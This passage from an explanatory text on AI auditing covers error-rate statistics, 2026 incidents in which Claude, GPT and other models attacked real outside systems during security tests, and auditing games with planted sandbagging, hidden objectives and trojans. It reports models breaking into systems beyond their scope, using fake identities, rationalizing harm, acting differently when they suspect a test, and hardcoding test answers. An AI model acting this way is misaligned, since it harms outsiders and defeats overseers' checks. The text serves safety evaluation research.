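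For Llama-3.1-8B, the program found 19 groups of failures, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks. For three other models, it found 10 to 18, compared with 2 to 6. Some of the additional groups may result from the search method, since writing many variations on one question produces clusters of similar failures. Llama-3.1-8B failed 71% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the benchmark the search started from. As with red-teaming, these figures do not estimate the model's error rate in ordinary use.

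### Which errors come to light

User reports have the opposite weakness. They come from ordinary use but cover only the errors people notice and bother to report. A goblin in an answer about tax is easy to notice, whereas someone who receives undeserved praise may believe it. Suppose 100 in a million responses contain a strange goblin and 10,000 contain harmful flattery. If one in 100 users who get a goblin reports it, and one in 10,000 who get flattery reports that, OpenAI would receive one complaint about each.

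Wu and colleagues use complaints to find possible problems, not to measure how common those problems are, because nobody knows how many conversations the complaints were drawn from. Complaints in the same online thread may also not be independent. OpenAI could calculate how often ChatGPT used "goblin" because, unlike outsiders, it had the conversations.

Developers' own tests can have a selection effect too. OpenAI builds one set from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average use. These error rates can even move in the opposite direction from those in real use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on these hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of unsafe content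 had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 cases, and the simulations did so in 12.

The simulations remove much, but not all, of this selection. The main experiments left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everything in Codex. The audit also looked for misalignment, so it might not have reported any goblin metaphors even if the conversations contained thousands.

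### When a search finds no errors

A search that finds nothing still gives some information about how common an error could be. If each response has the same probability p of containing the error, and the responses are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. If an auditor reads 1,000 responses and finds no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, so an auditor would need to read about 8,500 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

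Seeing an error once may not be enough to recognize it as a new pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably find a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 responses, they could rule out new types that occurred more than 2.86 times per 100,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.43 per 100,000. Such an audit can easily miss much rarer errors. An error that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, which is why OpenAI still uses red-teaming to look for rare, severe failures.

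The rule also assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the audit catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. In April 2025, OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so the lack of recorded failures put no upper bound on how often it occurred.

Finally, the bound applies only to the sample's overall mix of responses. Among 1,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT responses, about 25 would have come from the Nerdy personality. If none of the 1,000 contained a particular error, the overall rate would probably be below 0.3%, but the rate among Nerdy responses could still be as high as 11%.

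## Claude's attacks on real systems during security tests

Developers can also search stored transcripts for errors that no user would report. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then looked for similar cases in its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organizations.

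All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information, the "flag", by breaking into a machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercises. No customers took part, but nobody had set out to provoke an attack on outsiders, so these were accidental field errors during a test.

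Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked the real company in four runs. An internal Anthropic research model broke into a company's system after its own target had shut down, then stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

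In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the run going, and the model broke into an outside system.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still do so about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than others, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

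### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real systems because they took them to be part of the exercise, as the prompts had falsely stated that there was no internet access. It added that security exercises often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend). On this account, the models could tell real systems from simulated ones but had received false information.

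The models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought, and this was most of the evidence that they believed it. In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said it believed. Its new diagnosis was biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify an action, and recklessness, which means continuing with a task even when this could cause harm.

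Anthropic could not have used the models' statements to choose between the two diagnoses. A model would call the internet a simulation whether it had honestly mistaken it for one or had settled on that conclusion because it allowed the task to continue. If the probability of such statements is 0.95 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, so Anthropic needed evidence that would differ between the two cases.

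### What Mythos 5 treated as real

Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 of the 1,881 actions in its transcript. Around action 81, its reasoning noted signs of the real internet and stated that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". By the next action, it had concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct. This may have been an ordinary mistake, since a language model's training data ends some time before people use it.

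Anthropic tested whether the model could recognize the evidence by giving separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real for only 1% of actions, described the outputs as simulated for 72%, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

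This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 could tell a real network from a simulated one. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the comparison is uneven. Anthropic asked the copies whether each output was real, and they had not read a prompt saying that everything was simulated. Someone with good reason to trust such a prompt should interpret the same output differently.

How long the prompt could justify believing in a simulation depends on whether the outputs were independent evidence. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent outputs would then cancel the prompt's effect, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and Mythos 5 saw far more than ten. But the outputs were not independent, because a simulation good enough to imitate one website could probably imitate many,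 so later websites would add little evidence. The July diagnosis was therefore not unreasonable, although Mythos 5 could have looked for evidence that is hard to imitate, and it never tested its surroundings systematically.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although it had seen many more signs of the real internet by then. After the harness replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time, the share jumped to about 40%. Nothing outside the model had changed then, so its answers seem to have depended on the transcript's wording as well as on what the model had found.

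Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and 27% when told that the operators would not read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

### Cues that changed the words but not the actions

Answers to questions cannot show what caused the attack, so Anthropic resampled the transcript after adding signs that the surroundings were real or simulated. Each run lasted five turns. When signs of a real system were added just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, when the model was only exploring, neither kind of sign significantly affected its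 actions.

One explanation is that the model's actions did not depend on whether the target was real. Another is that they did, but the possibility that the target was real was not enough to stop it. Anthropic tested this by adding a line to the latest output that stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by the original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

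Mythos 5's response to the unambiguous line therefore shows that it could use the distinction between real and simulated systems. It looked for a simulated alternative, which it would have had no reason to do if it had read the line only as an order to stop. When the evidence was weaker, the aim of completing the task seems to have outweighed the possibility of harm, much as the background outweighed the bird in the Waterbirds network.

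The model's own recent activity also mattered. Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took between reading the message and reaching a harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

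The reminder was still in the transcript three turns later, so the model had not lost the information. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it also contributed to the biased reading of new evidence. An auditor who tested the model only right after the reminder would have greatly overestimated how well it respected the limits of a task.

These replays begin in the middle of a transcript that already contains questionable actions, and the model may continue partly because continuing fits what came before. They show what could have stopped this attack once it was under way, but not how often Mythos 5 would begin one.

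### Descriptions of the model's activations

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 encoded the internet as real while calling it simulated. It mainly used a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in which one language model describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary text and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Researchers using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, but they can read an NLA's description without doing so.

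However, NLAs can *confabulate*, or add plausible details that are not in the activation. A description can be accurate enough to help rebuild the activation and still contain invented details. It may also draw on the subject of the nearby text, so a sentence about a payment page could lead to a description of a real payment page even if the model had not encoded the page as real.

In 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulated environment. The NLA gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of them (19%), although the surrounding text did not suggest that anything was real. Anthropic also used a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Scores for words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared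 with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubts. Interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often the NLA gives the same signal when a model really is in a simulation. If that rate were 15%, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, and the finding would mean little. At 2%, the ratio would be over 9, but the signal would still show only that the model encoded the internet as real, not that it used this information.

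The NLA also described some of the model's answers as rationalizations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic notes that the NLA may just have been describing the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing.

Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not, but then carried on with its task. Ten of these answers had a rationalization signal, while answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped had no reliable signal. This comparison is useful only if there were enough answers in which the model stopped. At the same signal rate, a set of 15 answers would contain no signals about 48% of the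 time.

### What Opus 4.7 treated as permitted

The diagnosis of Opus 4.7 is clearer. The model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag, then discovered the real company and attacked that too. In its reasoning, it described the website and its users as real. When Anthropic asked it at various points whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. But 75% of the time it said it was authorized to access the system. It thought the most likely explanation was that a real company had arranged to take part in the exercise, and gave this an average probability of 47%.

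These answers suggest the model's mistake was about permission. Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcript with different additions and counting how often the model acted against the company.

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Took more intrusive action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
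| Banner on the company's system denying access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about authorization changed what the model did, but further evidence that the company was real did not. The business record was unlikely to have much effect, because Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real. It is still a useful control, since it shows that adding text alone does not stop the attack. The model also attacked while writing that the target was real, which is better evidence that realism did not deter it.

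The banner is better evidence of the learned concept than the operator's message. A model may obey a direct order even if it wouldn't otherwise consider the action permitted, but the banner only gave information about the system, and in most replays the model acted on it without being told to. If there were 48 replays for each addition, which fits the unrounded percentages, the true rate after an operator's message could be as high as about 6%, despite the zero in the last row.

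Opus 4.7 seems to have followed a rule such as "anything I can reach that shares the target's name is part of the exercise". The rule would work in a properly sealed exercise, because the model could reach only systems that were part of it. But it is a shortcut, and when the internet was open, it led the model to overextend the category of permitted targets to include real systems. The prompt did not help, because it never stated which systems were in scope.

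When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's working system, Opus 4.7 correctly conceded every time that the authorization did not. Without such a question, the model considered ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. But the question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with its users might have conceded the same thing even if it had been authorized. The replays with the banner are better evidence because nobody suggested an answer.

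### A model that stopped once

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had ended its attack unprompted. That model was the most recent of the three, so the incidents were consistent with more advanced models responding better. Anthropic cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

In replays that started from the point where the research model had recognized a real company and stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was apparently lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if the same misreading carried over from one action to the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

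The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, so the name did matter. The model always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, compared with 14% of the time when the opening was neutral. As with Mythos 5, how real the situation seemed could control the model's actions, but it did so reliably only when the text left no doubt.

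The research model had also spent much longer than Mythos 5 considering whether the internet was real. When copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from this period separately, they judged 66% of it to be real. In its original reasoning, the model had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and most of the rest as ambiguous. This gap is much smaller than the one for Mythos 5, which suggests that Mythos 5's gap was partly due to it rarely considering the question. The research model still reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of this period.

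The model behaved very differently when Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every replay, it ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up. Neither model was determined to attack outsiders from the beginning, and the lack of a working way to end the task probably contributed to both incidents.

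### What the tests before release missed

Anthropic's pre-release audits had found milder forms of the same habits. Claude Fable 5, for example, had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after describing it as unethical. But the audits revealed nothing as severe as the incidents. They had never included a security exercise that had mixed evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

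Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and giving up. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests. This was a warning, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so it was too small to interpret. Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, so Anthropic released it. OpenAI had made a similar choice when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o that users liked. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

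A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through the training of Mythos 5 and trained another version from it with more of these tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the checkpoint scored 5.2 on average, the final Mythos 5 scored 4.1, and the version with more of the tasks scored 2.8. Because both versions started from the same checkpoint, this is fairly good evidence that the extra training reduced biased reasoning.

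Biased reasoning does not fully explain why Mythos 5 was so harmful. Several older models had worse average scores on the same test but took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the incidents. In that simulation, a model could complete the task only by going outside the task's stated limits. Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%), but still higher than for the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%).

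Anthropic warns against taking these rates literally. Another model ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in real use. The models were also right that they were in a simulation. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. This is consistent with a model that attacks only when it sincerely believes its targets are fake, but it is equally consistent with a model that adopts this view so that it can continue.

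The habit may have started in training, where models often work with imitation websites. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that such training could bias a model towards assuming a simulation whenever it is uncertain. That assumption would be another shortcut that is correct in nearly all of training but wrong on the real internet. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because the excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause.

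### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident between July 25 and 28, 2026, according to the report quoted by Willison (2026). AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

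AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. For this reason, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* to grouping the incidents together. In its published system prompt, AISI described a capture-the-flag exercise but did not tell the model that it was offline. Mythos 5 still described real people as simulated, so this kind of error can occur without a false statement about internet access like the one Anthropic made.

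AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July about what the models believed. In August, its researchers were unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI and Anthropic then investigated in parallel, shared their findings and published separate assessments on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

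In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started with a summary of the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They corrected passages that wrongly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real outsider and not a permitted target. They had the model continue from the edited summary while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

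When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

The gap between the model's answers and its actions is striking, but two details make it less so. The researchers counted preparations as continuing the attack, even if the model never completed it. And although the model received reasons to abandon the attack, the summary still listed it among the next steps.

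Anthropic ended the PyPI plan with a single line, while AISI's 16 clarifications failed. This may be because Anthropic's line was in the latest output, while AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary of earlier work. The scope reminder lost much of its effect within three turns, which supports this explanation, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and in what they counted as an attack.

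Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. For the other models, the apparent gap may partly reflect how readily they agree that something could cause harm.

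### Reasons that pointed only one way

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that did not support its answer. In 90% of answers, it cited a file in the maintainer's project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file is about as likely to appear in a real maintainer's project as in a simulated one. Mythos 5 also argued that the designers of an exercise would never let it attack a real person, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

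The researchers listed 15 types of invalid reason. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers infer that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete a task influences the conclusion. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid reasons.

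The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because models naturally give reasons for thinking the maintainer is simulated only when that is their answer. The researchers also compiled their list from answers they had already seen, so it may cover Mythos 5's usual arguments better than those of other models.

A further experiment avoids part of this problem by tracking how the answers changed. As Mythos 5 continued its attack from the summary with all 16 clarifications, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model read the results of its actions, without its reasoning, and judged whether they linked the maintainer to the exercise. It judged that the results counted against a link in 18 of 25 replays, for a link in one, and neither way in six. The answers therefore moved against most of the evidence, as they had in Anthropic's transcript. This is some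 of the best evidence for biased reasoning, because a strong initial belief in a simulation could explain why Mythos 5 didn't change its mind, but not why it became more certain.

Both organizations used language models to classify most of the transcripts and answers, so a classification error could affect many of their figures. The organizations have arranged for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to conduct its own review. Anthropic's agreement initially gave METR eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

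### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic's simulation, which also counted less extreme acts such as faking an identity, gave much higher rates of 31% and 33% for the two newer models it included. The rates evidently depend heavily on test design, but they fell sharply after Mythos 5 in both simulations.

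A low rate can have different causes. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code either, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model with the same tendencies as GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles. The higher rates for OpenAI's later models fit this possibility, at 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The 32% figure is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

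XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models behave better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that newer models more often recognize alignment tests. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use.

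A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack more freely because it thinks its targets are fake, while one that suspects an alignment test may hold back because it thinks researchers are judging its conduct. A simulated exercise can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger, depending on which of these the model suspects. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because models in the incidents said this about real systems too.

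Anthropic's best evidence for the training explanation is that a version of Mythos 5 given more tasks about accepting obstacles reasoned with less bias. Anthropic also replayed the original PyPI transcript with several models, starting from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. The PyPI replays used a record of real events, which should look less like a test than a simulation does. But they cover only one turn, and the newer models were continuing actions that another model had chosen.

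Neither kind of evidence rules out awareness of being tested, because the extra training could have increased that awareness too. Comparing only the runs in which no model mentions a test would not solve this problem, because a model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 2% of runs, but when AISI asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. A more direct experiment would be to find the activations that encode "this is a test" in a newer model, weaken them, and check whether the attacks return.

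## Models with deliberately planted faults

Researchers can check an audit method by training a fault into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. When Anthropic and AISI investigated Mythos 5's attacks, they didn't know the true cause, so they could not check whether their methods had found it. Waterbirds also contains a planted fault, but most researchers who use it already know to look at the background.

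The organizers of such a contest know the right diagnosis, so they can count hits and misses. If they include sound models as well, they can count false alarms, which determine how much an alarm is worth:

likelihood ratio of an alarm = share of faulty models flagged / share of sound models flagged

An auditor who flags 90% of faulty models and 60% of sound ones is only 1.5 times as likely to flag a faulty model as a sound one, so a flag should raise the probability of a fault from 50% to just 60%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looking for models trained to underperform on tests at first classified only one of five models correctly. They missed one of the two faulty models and flagged all three sound ones.

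### Explanation methods and unsuspected features

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanation methods can reveal a spurious feature that the auditor does not already suspect. They trained networks to classify X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In the training pictures of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the fault, they added the planted feature to pictures it had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the class linked to the feature, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of feature and class.

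They tested saliency maps, TCAV, and a method that ranks the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

A saliency map that highlights the tag is weaker evidence that the network uses the tag than it appears. The maps seemed to work when the researchers already knew about the tag. On the hand X-rays, maps from the four methods had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to the tag's outline, where 1 means identical. But the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61 when the researchers showed tagged X-rays to a sound network, which ignored the tag. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

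An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at pictures without one. On such pictures, the maps for the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. The maps from those three methods therefore differed between the networks, but an auditor who has only the faulty network cannot compare them, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

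Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
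|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were warned and saw TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, saliency maps and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by one point compared with the sound model's, so they may have made people a little more careful. Influential training pictures lowered both models' ratings equally, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general rather than helping them detect the fault.

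*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task. Still, the saliency maps show that explanations of faulty and sound models can differ without alerting an auditor who sees only one of the explanations.

### Triggers planted in an image classifier

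In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans* in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a learned rule that makes the network produce an unexpected output when the input contains a certain trigger. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network output "cicada" 31% of the time.

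The researchers first gave 16 saliency methods pictures that contained a patch. Most struggled to highlight the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

*Feature synthesis* methods use the network's weights to construct images that push it towards a chosen answer, so they don't need a picture containing the trigger. If a fork is the trigger for "cicada", a good method applied to "cicada" should produce something that looks like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones on 1,000 people. A separate group of 100 saw the images from each method, and the remaining 100 saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options.

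No single method helped people find the right trigger more than 50% of the time, and none worked for visual styles. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. If k is the share of answers in which people really recognized the trigger, and they guessed the rest, then

share correct = k + (1 − k) / 8

A score of 50% therefore corresponds to a k of only about 43%. A real auditor also has no list of eight options that includes the right answer. Combining all nine methods gave the best average score, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

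The best methods came from research on adversarial attacks. One new method, for example, searches for natural pictures that fool the network when pasted into another picture. This is red-teaming with access to the weights, and here it helped people more than pictures of what individual neurons respond to.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to conceal this objective. In a contest, four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

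Teams in the game used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, report that teams identified the objective by examining which of the autoencoder's features were active. The game also introduced a way to question a model without access to its activations, in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

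Three of the four teams found the concealed objective, which shows that people can do it but not how reliably. Even if the teams had worked independently under identical conditions, this result would be consistent with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The organizers could not repeat the game with the same people, because they then knew the answer.

### AuditBench and its automated auditor

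Sheshadri and colleagues addressed both problems by using many models and an automated auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained separate models on conversations that demonstrated each behaviour and on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

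The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk to the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten predictions, and another model counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
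|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

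The best tools did not use activations, but tools that did use them helped with some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations, and success fell by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

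Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on average, but the researchers describe one case where they helped, involving a model that opposed AI regulation. The auditor discovered this opposition in only 1 of 16 runs without an extra tool, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. The researchers picked this case to illustrate a success, so it does not show what an auditor should usually expect. Other tools worked better on the same model. The auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

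Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help the auditor, a problem they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One cause was that the auditor did not use the tool. When one tool let the auditor have the model continue raw text, but the auditor had to write the prompts itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. The helper model seems to have mattered mainly because it wrote these prompts.

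Another cause was misleading evidence. When the auditor steered models towards honesty, they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The auditor also failed to recognize what correct evidence meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

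AuditBench is better at measuring hits than false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten predictions were wrong. A developer with an unfamiliar model would have ten predictions to check and no assurance that any was right.

### Hidden rules and misleading explanations

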